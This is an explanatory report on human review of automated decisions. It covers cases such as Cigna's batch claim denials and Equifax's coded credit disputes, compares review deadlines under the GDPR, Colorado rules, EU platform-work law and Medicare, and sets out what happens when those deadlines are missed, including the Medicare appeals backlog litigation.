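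Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor alone refused 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Each month, Cigna sent the doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

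Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. About 104 doctors, each working 120 hours a month, would have had to do nothing else. The former executive who developed the system defended it by saying that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors and would add to the cost of medicine. He also said that the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

Before PxDx, Cigna often paid for cheap tests because a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. Its staff expected this to produce 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a doctor had examined each claim in the usual way, the reviews would have cost more than they saved. Cigna added the test. PxDx made it profitable to refuse small claims that the company would often have paid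 before.

The company also estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal, which would mean about 15,000 appeals against the 300,000 refusals. A Maryland doctor appealed the refusal to cover his $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer decided that the test was necessary, seven months after he had taken it.

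Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed the system to speed up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. It also disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" but denied that it was an algorithm. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. Even by this account, the doctors did not necessarily see a patient's medical records.

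Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the company argued that its process met this promise because doctors used the system. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plans' plain wording. The patients can therefore pursue a claim that Cigna breached its duty to them. The judge dismissed their separate claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

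The ruling was preliminary. It concerned the wording of insurance plans rather than a general right to human review, and it was based on what the patients alleged, which they had not yet proved. Still, the judge clearly rejected the idea that a doctor's signature is enough to make a computer's decision the doctor's own. The case is moving slowly. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It proposed that the patients ask to represent a wider class by 29 October, and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is pending in Connecticut. Until one of them reaches a judgment, the figure of 1.2 seconds rests on the internal records and is in dispute.

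### Credit-report disputes as two-digit codes

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Americans have for decades had a right to something like a review of their credit files. A person who finds an error can dispute it, and the credit agency must then carry out a reasonable reinvestigation and pass the relevant information to the "furnisher", the bank or other company that supplied the disputed item. The right covers the facts in a file, not the lender's decision based on them, but the agencies face the same problem of volume.

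Equifax, one of the three big credit reporting agencies, handles about 765,000 disputes a month. If each dispute took half an hour to review, Equifax would need almost 3,200 reviewers, each spending 120 hours a month on disputes. At ten minutes per dispute, it would still need more than 1,000.

*Consent Order* (2025), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, describes how Equifax handled disputes. For most disputes about a debt, Equifax sent the furnisher (the company that had reported the debt) a form with one or two numeric codes for the type of complaint, sometimes a short description, and any documents the person had supplied. People who complained online had to choose from a short list of descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the codes. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code telling Equifax to keep, change or delete the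 item, and had no way to explain what it had investigated.

The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the furnisher's reply without any review in the vast majority of disputes, even when Equifax's own records or the person's documents contradicted the reply. It also found that Equifax staff did not look at most of the documents people sent online, which broke company policy. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

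Suppose the woman in Leeds had her dispute handled this way. The agency would send her closing statement to the old creditor, along with a code. If the creditor's database still showed the debt as open, the creditor would confirm it. The agency would accept that answer, even though it came from the company that made the mistake, and tell her that it had investigated and found the entry correct.

Poor reviews also produce more requests. Equifax had no effective way to recognise people who were disputing an item again because Equifax had failed to correct it the first time. If somebody disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, its policy was to presume the later disputes frivolous unless they contained new information. A person whose original evidence had gone unread therefore had to find different evidence to prove the same point. The lender with 6,000 requests could create a similar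 cycle. If a quarter of the 3,857 people who received a token review asked again, it would have 964 more requests the following month.

Many people take their problem to the regulator instead. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 5.8 million concerned credit or consumer reporting. That category had 150,000 complaints in 2019, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Some of these people had already used the credit reporting agencies' own procedure, and the CFPB (2025) reports to Congress each year on such complaints.

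Genuine errors can't explain all of this growth. The CFPB (2026) blames credit repair firms and others for misusing the system. These firms charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. Mondaq reports that the agencies' software rejects batches of complaints that share the same phrases, and that the CFPB has acknowledged the agencies must work out how to respond when people use tools like ChatGPT to write complaints. The software may catch a credit repair firm's template, but it will also catch people who copy a model letter in good faith, and it may miss a firm that has AI write every letter differently.

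The CFPB itself is now short of capacity. Its latest staffing plan would leave its complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). In June 2026 it changed its complaint process to check identities more strictly and focus on complaints that deserve a substantive response. This is reasonable if the bureau can identify those complaints without reading them all.

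Enforcement has weakened at the same time, although one important case continues. The CFPB sued Experian, another of the big three agencies, in January 2025. In *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the bureau alleges that Experian routinely only forwarded disputes and applied the furnisher's answer, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. In October 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence in early 2026. The bureau has dropped other enforcement work, including an action against TransUnion, the third agency.

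In Daily Kos' *Credit bureaus are leaving more mistakes on frustrated consumers’ reports*, ProPublica compared how often the three agencies resolved complaints in the consumer's favour before and after the CFPB's new leadership cut back its work in February 2025. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had promised reforms and accepted continuing oversight under its consent order, showed no similar decline.

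The agencies reply that many complaints are illegitimate, and Experian says that it investigates all the legitimate ones. Baseless complaints could explain TransUnion's figures. Total complaints roughly doubled, so if all the additional ones were baseless, an agency that treated genuine complaints as before would see its rate fall by half. Experian's rate fell so far that the same explanation would require its complaints to have increased about twentyfold. Equifax presumably received more complaints too, yet its rate held up. A comparison of three companies can't prove that oversight made the difference, but volume alone is a poor explanation for why Experian stopped correcting files and Equifax did not.

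## Setting a deadline for the answer

A courier in Milan who asks a delivery platform to review a decision should get an answer within two weeks. A loan applicant in Leeds may have to wait a month, and a tenant in Denver may have to wait 45 days. These limits apply whatever the organisation's workload, although some laws allow extra time in certain cases.

### The deadlines compared

The deadline usually runs from when the organisation receives the request. For platform workers, the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a duty to reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the worker's challenge. The table also covers US credit-report disputes and Medicare Advantage appeals, which have fixed deadlines and high volumes.

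| Procedure | Clock starts | Answer due | Extension | Text relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review under the GDPR | Receipt of the request | Without undue delay, at most one month | Two more months where necessary, given the complexity and number of the requests | GDPR, Article 12(3) |
| Human review under the UK GDPR | Receipt of the request | Without undue delay, at most one month | Two more months if the request is complex or the person makes a number of requests | ICO, draft guidance of March 2026 |
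| Review for platform workers | Receipt of the request | Two weeks | None | Platform Work Directive, Article 11; Ogletree Deakins |
| Human review in Colorado | Receipt of the request | Acknowledgement in 10 days, answer in 45 | None stated | Colorado Department of Law, August draft, Rule 7.7 |
| Complaint to an online platform | Receipt of the complaint | In a "timely" manner, with no number of days | Not applicable | Digital Services Act, Article 20 |
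| Dispute about a US credit report | Receipt of the dispute | Usually 30 days | 15 more days if the person sends relevant information during the 30 | Fair Credit Reporting Act, section 611 |
| Medicare Advantage appeal, standard | Receipt of the appeal | 30 days for a treatment, 7 for a drug under Medicare Part B, 60 for a payment | Up to 14 days for a treatment | Federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.590 |
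| Medicare Advantage appeal, urgent | Receipt of the appeal | 72 hours | Up to 14 days, except for Part B drugs | Federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.590 |

Article 12(3) of the GDPR requires the organisation to provide "information on action taken" within a month. A lender might argue that writing to say it has assigned a reviewer is enough. That argument is weak because Article 22 gives people a right to the review itself, but the wording of Article 12(3) leaves some room for it. In its draft, the ICO more clearly tells organisations to act on the request within the month. A lender that needs longer has to tell the applicant and explain why before the first month ends.

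Several deadlines can also run one after another. In Colorado's example of the refused lease, the tenant learns only after asking for her personal data that the landlord's system ignored an investigation. Under the August draft, the landlord has 30 days to tell her about the adverse decision, 45 to send the data and another 45 to complete the review. The landlord could meet every deadline and still take 120 days, not counting the time she takes to make her requests. The draft would suspend the decision where possible, but only once she asks for a review or a correction. A tenant who suspects an error would do better to request the review and the data together. Under the GDPR, an access request followed by a review request could take two months, or six if the organisation extended both.

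The Digital Services Act sets no deadline in days for a platform's own complaint system. Platforms must publish the median time they take, but the median can be one day even if a tenth of users wait half a year. If a user then goes to an outside dispute settlement body, that body normally has 90 days, or up to 180 for a highly complex dispute.

### Four countries out of 27

Most platform workers cannot yet rely on the two-week deadline. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, EUobserver, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Malta and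 Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, which is separate from their right to a review.

In late November, eight governments, including Germany's, had not published draft legislation, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, estimated that about half of the 24 countries then without a law were debating one. Both counts left out Lithuania, which appears only in the December list. Silvia Rainone, a senior researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, does not find the delay especially surprising in countries with recent or upcoming elections, such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

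A government that is late in putting the EU's platform work directive into national law faces a warning letter from the European Commission, then possibly a case at the Court of Justice and a fine. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing the EU's whistleblower directive. The platforms don't pay these fines, and they benefit from the delay because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A courier in Berlin can ask a court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as possible. Otherwise the courier has only the GDPR's one-month deadline, which applies only if no human played a meaningful part in the decision.

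### Colorado's 10 and 45 days

Colorado's final rules probably keep the draft deadlines, but the published summaries leave some doubt. According to Mondaq, the October draft kept the 10-day deadline for acknowledging a request and the 45-day deadline for answering it. The National Law Review's summary of the final rules, which the state adopted on 19 November, covers the duty to provide a review but gives no time limit.

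The hearing on 26 October seems to have given the department little reason to change the periods. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes arguments about material influence, the meaning of a meaningful review, overlap with federal credit law and the time businesses have to prepare, but does not list the length of the review period among the main themes. In the US Chamber of Commerce's comments, Crenshaw treats 45 days as a reasonable model. The Chamber wanted to extend a separate 15-day period, for telling people which third parties hold their data, to match the 45 days used elsewhere in the rule.

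The Chamber was more worried about the start date. It asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the rules and the first duties under them, or for the duties to begin in stages. Moore & Van Allen explain that the rules become final 20 days after publication, and that the attorney general must first give a formal opinion on them. The state would have to publish the rules by 12 December for them to be final on 1 January.

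### Does high volume excuse delay?

The "number of the requests" in Article 12(3) could mean all the requests an organisation has received. In that case, a lender with a large backlog could give itself three months for every review. The phrase could also mean only the requests from one person, which would make the extension much harder to use.

The ICO takes the narrower view. Its draft gives extra time for a complex request, or when one person sends several. The UK's 2025 act supports this reading, because its extension provision refers to requests made by the data subject. A British lender therefore does not get extra time just because thousands of other people have complained.

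The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its 2023 guidelines on the right of access that a large company cannot extend the deadline merely because it receives many requests. But a temporary, unusually large number of requests, for example after extraordinary publicity about the company's activities, may be a legitimate reason for an extension. The Board still expects organisations to have procedures that can handle normal demand on time. These guidelines concern requests for copies of personal data, but Article 12(3) also sets the deadline for reviews, so the same reasoning should apply.

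If a news story about a lender's scoring system brought in several thousand requests in a fortnight, a lender in France could probably extend the deadline for them, while one in the UK could extend it only for the complex ones. If a free drafting tool permanently tripled the number of requests, neither lender should get an extension because of volume, at least once it has had time to notice the change.

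There is a fair argument for leniency, since refusing an extension to a lender with twice as many requests as it can review does not give it more reviewers and may lead it to carry out token reviews. But applicants cannot control how many other people complain or how many reviewers the lender employs, and if any backlog justified an extension, organisations could gain time by understaffing. The Board's distinction between a surge and normal demand largely addresses both concerns, though somebody has to decide when a surge has lasted long enough to count as normal demand.

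An overloaded lender might also call every case complex to extend the deadline. Under the Board's guidelines, a request is not complex merely because answering it takes great effort. A dispute about one cleared debt, with one closing statement attached, is simple. A forty-page objection written by a chatbot is harder to classify, because it may contain a single point that somebody has to find. A regulator could check how often the lender extends the deadline. If the share of extended cases rose from 5% to 60% in the month that requests tripled, complexity probably would not explain the increase.

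The American rules in the table give no general extension for volume. A credit agency gets 15 more days only if the person sends it relevant information, and an insurer can extend a Medicare Advantage appeal only if the patient asks or the delay is in the patient's interest. Colorado's August draft has no extension, but it lets a company's capacity count toward whether a review is commercially reasonable, so high volume might justify refusing a review but not finishing it late. A company that expects to miss the 45-day deadline would therefore have a reason to refuse the review at the start, if it had the specific evidence the draft requires.

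### Tiers, urgent cases and pauses

A single deadline is easy to explain, but it has to suit decisions as different as an application for a store card and one for a lease. Medicare Advantage sets different deadlines for appeals about treatments, certain drugs and payments. An insurer cannot easily move an appeal to a longer deadline, because the deadline depends on what the patient asked for. Deadlines based on complexity would be easier to manipulate, since the organisation would normally decide which cases were complex.

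Deadlines can also be tiered by the organisation's size. In 2021 the European Commission proposed giving platforms one week to answer a worker's request for review, with an option for member states to give small and medium-sized platforms two weeks. The final directive gives every platform two weeks. Extra time helps a small firm whose only reviewer is on holiday, but a courier without work loses income just as quickly at a small platform as at a large one.

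An urgent track helps people who would suffer serious harm during an ordinary wait. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer must use the 72-hour track if a doctor indicates that the standard period could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. A rejected tenant or a locked-out account holder has no equivalent of the doctor to screen out less urgent requests, so the law would need another test that an organisation can check quickly, such as a date for leaving the flat or a frozen salary payment.

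The urgent track works only if few people use it, because urgent cases use reviewer time that would otherwise go to ordinary ones. Suppose the lender's ten reviewers complete 2,400 reviews a month, receive the same number of requests and have 2,400 people waiting. An ordinary request then takes a month. If a tenth of new requests go to the front, the team has time for 2,160 ordinary reviews a month, and clearing the existing queue takes three or four days longer. If half go to the front, clearing the queue takes two months. An online form with an optional "urgent" box would probably push the urgent share towards half, especially if drafting tools began ticking the box automatically.

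The law could also pause the clock while the organisation waits for missing evidence. This is fair when only the applicant has the document, and it avoids a refusal on day 30 because a payslip would not arrive until day 32. UK law already pauses the clock when an organisation reasonably needs to clarify what an access request covers, but that rule does not apply to requests for human review.

Pauses are easy to abuse. A lender with a backlog could ask for a bank statement on day 29, even if it already had one, and gain several weeks. The law could prevent most of this by allowing one pause per case, only for documents the organisation needs and does not hold, and only if it asks early. Colorado's 10-day acknowledgement would be a natural time to ask. Under the August draft, the company must then confirm that it has received the request and explain how it will process it, but it need not check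 for missing evidence. A company that did check would have up to 35 days left to obtain the documents and finish the review.

### Unemployment appeals and percentage targets

A law can require an organisation to answer a certain share of cases on time, instead of setting a deadline for every case. The United States does this for unemployment benefits. If a state refuses someone benefits, they can appeal and get a hearing. Under a federal regulation, a state is prompt enough if it issues at least 60% of first-level decisions within 30 days of the appeal and at least 80% within 45 days. Many of these appeals challenge decisions that officials made, so they are evidence about deadlines and volume rather than about automation.

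When the pandemic began, new claims for benefits rose from a little over 200,000 a week in early March 2020 to about six million a week at the start of April. Appeals followed as states worked through the claims and refused some. Most states had met both targets before the pandemic, but most fell well short during the surge, and timeliness remained poor after new claims returned to normal levels around the end of 2021. It has since improved, but unevenly, and some states were still deciding pandemic appeals in 2023.

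The surge in unemployment appeals led to long delays, whereas high volume at Equifax coincided with answers that nobody had checked. One likely reason is that an unemployment appeal includes a hearing. The hearing officer can shorten it, but the claimant would notice if the officer just clicked a button, and nobody watches a lender's reviewer in the same way.

Percentage targets leave room for hard cases, such as an appeal in which a witness is ill. They also avoid treating an agency that answers 99% of people on time as a lawbreaker. However, a fifth of appellants could wait indefinitely without the state missing either target. Once a case has passed day 45, deciding it quickly no longer helps the state meet the targets, and can even lower its percentages, because the targets count only decided cases.

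Suppose a tribunal receives 800 appeals a month, can decide 1,000 and has 2,000 old appeals left over from a surge. If it decides new appeals first, it can decide all 800 promptly each month, along with 200 old ones. It then meets both targets, with 80% of its decisions made within 30 days, but the last of the old cases waits another ten months.

If the tribunal takes the oldest appeals first, it clears those 2,000 in two months. But new appeals wait in the meantime, so it issues no decisions within 45 days for about four months and none within 30 days for about six. The same staff decide the same number of cases in both versions, but the tribunal that takes appeals in order looks much worse when measured against the deadline.

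A law can reduce this problem by also measuring cases that are still waiting. The US Department of Labor sets a standard of 30 days for the average age of pending first-level appeals, and the tribunal that neglected its old cases would do badly on it. For human reviews, a law could reasonably combine a percentage target for the whole organisation, which the regulator could use to judge it, with a longer absolute limit that each applicant could enforce.

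### When the team cannot grow

A deadline works well against delays that aren't caused by a shortage of reviewers. Suppose the lender can complete 2,400 reviews a month and receives 2,000 requests. If it still takes 28 days to answer, it has probably either got used to working close to the existing deadline or been leaving requests in a shared inbox before assigning them. A two-week deadline would force it to end either practice.

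The shorter deadline would not require a larger team in the long run, because the number of requests and the time per review would stay the same. To cut the wait from 28 days to 14, the lender would have to clear a one-time backlog of about 930 cases, which would take about ten weeks with room for 400 extra reviews a month.

A short deadline leaves less room for busy periods. At 2,400 reviews a month, the team can have 2,400 people waiting and still answer everyone within a month, but it can have only 1,120 waiting if the limit is two weeks. If a news story brought in 1,500 requests at once and nobody was already waiting, the team would miss the two-week deadline for some of them but could answer them all within a month.

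If requests rise to 6,000 a month and the lender changes nothing, a longer deadline only postpones the first late answers. If the lender answers requests in order, the wait grows by a day and a half each day. With a two-week deadline, people who ask after day 9 get late answers. That cutoff moves to day 20 with a one-month deadline, day 30 with Colorado's 45 days, and day 60 with the GDPR's full three months, including the extension.

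Those days are useful if the lender uses them to hire. Suppose it adds the 15 reviewers it needs to handle 6,000 requests a month, and they all start after three months. By then 10,800 people are waiting. The enlarged team can keep up with new requests but has no spare time for the backlog, so each new applicant still waits about 54 days. To cut the wait to a month, the lender would need another five reviewers for four months. If it staffed only for the new monthly volume, it would remain in breach of a one-month deadline indefinitely.

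If the lender instead cut its reviews to 12 minutes, its response times would look better than those of a competitor that kept half-hour reviews and fell behind. If an organisation still meets its deadline after requests triple and it has added no staff, the regulator should ask how long each review took.

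## What happens when the deadline is missed

If the lender doesn't answer the applicant in Leeds within a month, it has broken the law, but by default its refusal stands and she still has no loan. She therefore bears the burden of the delay. Other laws shift that burden to the organisation, a court or an independent reviewer.

| Default outcome | Example | What happens to the case |
|---|---|---|
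| Suspension | Colorado's August draft, Rule 7.7 | The adverse outcome waits, "where possible", until the review ends |
| Automatic approval | EU Services Directive, Article 13(4); Spain's Law 39/2015, Article 24 | The application succeeds, with exceptions |
| Fine or complaint | GDPR, Articles 77 and 83 | The refusal stands |
| Access to court | US employee benefit claims, 29 CFR 2560.503-1 | The claimant can sue at once |
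| Automatic transfer | Medicare Advantage, 42 CFR 422.590 | The file goes to an independent reviewer |

### Suspending the decision

Colorado's suspension begins when a person asks for a review, not when the deadline passes, but it also determines who is worse off if the answer is late. For example, a landlord who has declined to renew a lease cannot let the flat to anyone else until the review is over, so they have a reason to finish early.

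Suspending an adverse decision helps only people who already have what the decision would take away. The Colorado Department of Law would require notices to give the date on which an adverse outcome takes effect, and its examples include cuts to an energy subsidy and a scholarship. Suspending those cuts would keep the payments going, but suspending the refusal of a new loan would not help the applicant, who has no existing loan to keep.

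The rule could also fail because the August draft does not clearly require the notice to arrive before the outcome takes effect. The notice is due within 30 days of the decision, so someone could lose a subsidy on the first of the month and learn of the right to a review on the thirtieth. Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, has a better rule. A state must normally give at least ten days' notice before it cuts a service, and if the patient asks for a hearing in that time, the service normally continues until the hearing is decided. If the state wins, it may recover the cost of the continued service from the patient. This discourages weak requests, but it may also deter people with good cases who could not afford to repay.

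Suspension also attracts more weak requests as a backlog grows, because a tenant who expects to lose gains as much time as the review takes, whether that is ten days or six months.

If a bank had to lift a fraud freeze whenever the account holder asked for a review, a thief with the password could ask for one and then empty the account. The law could instead require the bank to lift the freeze only partly, letting rent and wages through but blocking transfers to new recipients.

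It is unclear whether Colorado's final rules suspend decisions during human review. The National Law Review describes the October draft as pausing the outcome, where possible, while a deployer corrects someone's data, but does not mention a pause during human review. Its summary of the adopted rules mentions neither pause.

### Approval by silence

The EU's Services Directive of 2006 covers permits that businesses need to offer services. Under Article 13(4), if an authority does not respond within the period it has set, the authorisation "shall be deemed to have been granted". Member states may choose another outcome for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. The directive does not cover financial services or health care, where a mistaken approval could do great harm.

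In Spain, someone who applies to a public authority and hears nothing by the deadline may generally treat the application as approved, a rule known as positive administrative silence. Any later decision by the authority can only confirm the approval. Other laws can reverse this rule, and it doesn't apply to several kinds of application, such as those for activities that could damage the environment.

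Spanish law normally treats silence in an appeal as a rejection. The main exception is when the original application also went unanswered, in which case the second silence counts as approval. A request for human review is much closer to an appeal than to a first application, so even Spain offers little precedent for approving a refused loan because the reviewer was late. One argument for treating silence as rejection is that an official has already considered the case and said no, but this argument is weaker when a computer made the first decision and nobody has looked at the file.

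Automatic approval gives an organisation the strongest reason to answer on time, but it doesn't encourage careful review. Suppose the lender receives 6,000 requests a month and can properly review 2,400. If a full review would overturn one refusal in five, automatic approval of the other 3,600 would give loans to 720 people who should have had them and 2,880 who should not. The bad approvals would total about £17 million of lending a month at £6,000 each. The lender could avoid them all by spending two minutes confirming each of the 3,600 refusals, or 120 hours in total. It would surely do so unless the law also required a minimum standard of review.

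Both sides can exploit the deadline. Applicants could use chatbots to send long objections at busy times, hoping that the team runs out of time. Authorities can gain time by asking for more documents. Under the Services Directive, the period starts only once the authority has everything it needs, and Spanish authorities can pause their deadlines while they wait for missing documents.

Automatic approval works best when a wrong approval does little harm. If half an hour of a reviewer's time costs a shop £15, the shop loses money by reviewing a £12 refund, even when it is right to refuse. Automatic approval would be dangerous for a medical licence, because patients would bear the risk of the authority's delay. Spanish law makes an approval granted by missed deadline void if the applicant lacks the essential requirements, but an unqualified doctor could treat many patients before anyone checked.

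### A fine that leaves the refusal in place

Under the GDPR, an automated decision stands even if the organisation misses the deadline for responding to a review request. An organisation that does not intend to act on a request must tell the person why within a month, and that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. The regulator can order the organisation to carry out the review. It can also fine the organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but a fine gives the applicant neither a review nor compensation.

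Letting the automated decision stand when the deadline is missed is the safest default for third parties, since no frozen account reopens and no licence is issued just because reviewers ran out of time. It also protects applicants least. If a lender ignored 3,600 requests a month, it would save 1,800 hours of review each month, or about £650,000 a year at £30 an hour. A 5% annual chance of a £10 million fine would cost it £500,000 a year on average, so a lender that cared only about money would ignore the requests. At a 10% chance, the average cost would rise to £1 million a year, and hiring the reviewers would be cheaper.

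Even a lender that fears a fine may just send everyone a template reply on time, because it is easier to prove that a reply was late than that a review was superficial.

In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act. For the first few years, the attorney general must generally give a business notice and 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). A landlord that had not finished a review by day 45 could presumably fix the violation by finishing it, so a tenant might wait well over 100 days without the landlord facing any penalty. The grace period does not cover knowing or repeated violations, according to the National Law Review, which should stop a company from relying on it for a permanent backlog.

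### Going straight to court

In the United States, someone whose employer's benefit plan refuses a claim must normally finish the plan's own appeal before suing. If the plan misses a deadline or otherwise fails to follow the required procedure, a federal regulation treats the claimant as having finished the appeal, so they can go to court.

Many plans give their administrators discretion over claims, and a court then asks only whether the refusal was reasonable. But if a plan breaks the rules on a disability claim, the regulation treats the claim as refused "without the exercise of discretion", so the judge would ordinarily decide it afresh. There is an exception if the violation was minor and harmless, happened for good cause or for reasons outside the plan's control, and was part of a good-faith exchange with the claimant. The exception does not cover a pattern of violations, so a backlog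 affecting thousands of people should not qualify, though a single lost email might.

This default is a serious threat to an organisation when a claim is large. A disability benefit of $2,000 a month is worth $240,000 over ten years, enough to justify a lawsuit. Few people would sue over a store card or even a £6,000 loan, and an organisation could exploit this by answering the large claims first and letting the small ones run late. The default would rarely be unsafe, because a judge examines the case before anything changes, but a court with its own backlog may be no faster than the organisation.

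Losing discretion could be a useful penalty even without a lawsuit. A law on human review could require an ombudsman or regulator to give no weight to the automated refusal after a missed deadline, so that the organisation must justify it from the beginning. This would penalise a lender for delay without granting a loan to every applicant whose review was late.

### Passing the case to an independent reviewer

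If a Medicare Advantage insurer misses the deadline for deciding an appeal, it is treated as having upheld its refusal and must send the file to an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. According to the *MA appeal chart*, a short guide to the procedure, neither the patient nor the doctor has to do anything. This matters because some people give up whenever they have to fill out another form, and those who have already waited a month without a decision are likely to have little patience for more paperwork.

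The insurer can't keep a refusal in place by delaying the appeal, but it might let difficult cases run late so that the independent reviewer does the work. Medicare has discouraged this by counting late appeals in the quality ratings that affect insurers' bonuses. A law for lenders could do the same by charging them the full cost of each transferred case, which should be more than the cost of a proper in-house review. The independent reviewer also depends on the file the organisation sends. An organisation that has not examined a case may send little more than the score and the refusal letter, so the applicant must be able to add evidence after the transfer.

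This default is hard to call unsafe, since a person still decides each case, but it needs a reviewer with time to spare. If the lender transferred its 3,600 surplus cases a month to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, the service's new cases would rise by about a fifth. If four more lenders with the same surplus did so too, its new cases would roughly double.

### More than 800,000 appeals waiting

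Traditional Medicare is an example of what happens when the next reviewer also has more cases than it can handle. A hospital that disputes a refused payment can appeal twice to Medicare's contractors and then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (OMHA), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The law gives the judge 90 days to decide.

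Around 2010, Medicare began nationwide audits by private firms that kept a share of any improper payments they recovered. Hospitals appealed in large numbers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that new appeals at the hearing stage rose from about 42,000 in 2010 to more than 430,000 in 2014. The average case took about 95 days in 2009, 415 days in 2014 and more than 1,100 days in 2017. In 2013, Medicare's hearings office stopped assigning most new appeals to judges because their dockets were full.

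The law did provide a default outcome. A hospital that had waited more than 90 days could skip the judge and go to the department's appeals board, and then to a federal court if the board was also late. Few hospitals found this attractive, because it meant giving up the hearing, which was often their best chance of winning, and the board had a large backlog of its own.

Medicare could also start taking back the disputed money after the second appeal, before the hearing, which had the longest wait. Family Rehabilitation, a home health company in Texas, faced the collection of about $7.6 million during an expected wait of three to five years for a hearing before a judge. It said it would go bankrupt before then, and in 2018 a court temporarily stopped the collection. A federal appeals court later rejected a similar claim by another Texas provider, partly because that company could have skipped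 the hearing.

The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group, and several hospitals sued HHS in 2014, as LaPointe recounts in *HHS Reduced Medicare Appeals Backlog by 19% Since Fall 2018*. The case's name changed with each health secretary. Judge James Boasberg dismissed it at first, but an appeals court revived it in *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (2016) and held that the 90-day limit was mandatory. That December, Boasberg ordered HHS to cut the backlog in stages and clear it by the end of 2020.

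HHS objected that it could meet those targets only by settling huge numbers of claims whether or not they were valid, which Medicare law did not allow. In *American Hospital Association v. Price* (2017), the appeals court set the order aside because Boasberg had not first established that HHS could lawfully comply. HHS had raised a serious concern that it would have to pay claims without reading them, much as a lender under pressure to clear a backlog confirms refusals without reading them.

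In November 2018, Boasberg issued a new order with later targets in *American Hospital Association v. Azar*. It required HHS to cut a starting backlog of 426,594 appeals by 19%, 49%, 75% and 100% by the end of four successive federal fiscal years, which end on 30 September, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers.

HHS reported its progress to the court every quarter. The counts below come from HHS's *ALJ Delay Status Report and Dashboard* (2020) and from accounts of its other reports by the American Hospital Association (2019, 2021), Becker's Hospital Review (*Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports*, 2019) and Norris (*HHS Makes Strides in Clearing Court-Mandated Appeals Backlog*, 2022).

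| Date | Appeals waiting | Reduction from the order's starting figure | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More than 886,000 | Before the order | None |
| September 2018 | 417,198 | Before the order | None |
| June 2019 | 318,254 | 25% | 19% by September 2019 |
| June 2020 | 201,292 | 53% | 49% by September 2020 |
| June 2021 | 86,063 | 80% | 75% by September 2021 |
| December 2021 | 52,641 | 88% | 100% by September 2022 |

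### What reduced the backlog

HHS met each of the first three targets at least three months early, but 56% of the total fall between 2015 and December 2021 came before the order existed, so meeting the targets early may overstate the order's effect.

Part of that earlier fall came from settlements. In 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount if they dropped their appeals over whether patients had needed to be admitted. More than 1,900 hospitals accepted and received about $1.3 billion for about 300,000 claims. Some of these appeals may have left the count before it reached 886,000, so it is uncertain how much the settlement contributed to the fall from that number. Medicare made further offers in 2016 and 2018.

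Fewer new cases also arrived after Medicare restricted the audits that had caused so many disputes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that appeals from these audits dropped from nearly 50,000 at the end of 2015 to 774 in 2018. The agency tried smaller measures too. JD Supra lists settlement conferences, statistical sampling and telephone discussions that could lead a contractor to reopen its own refusal, but cautions that these did not suit every provider.

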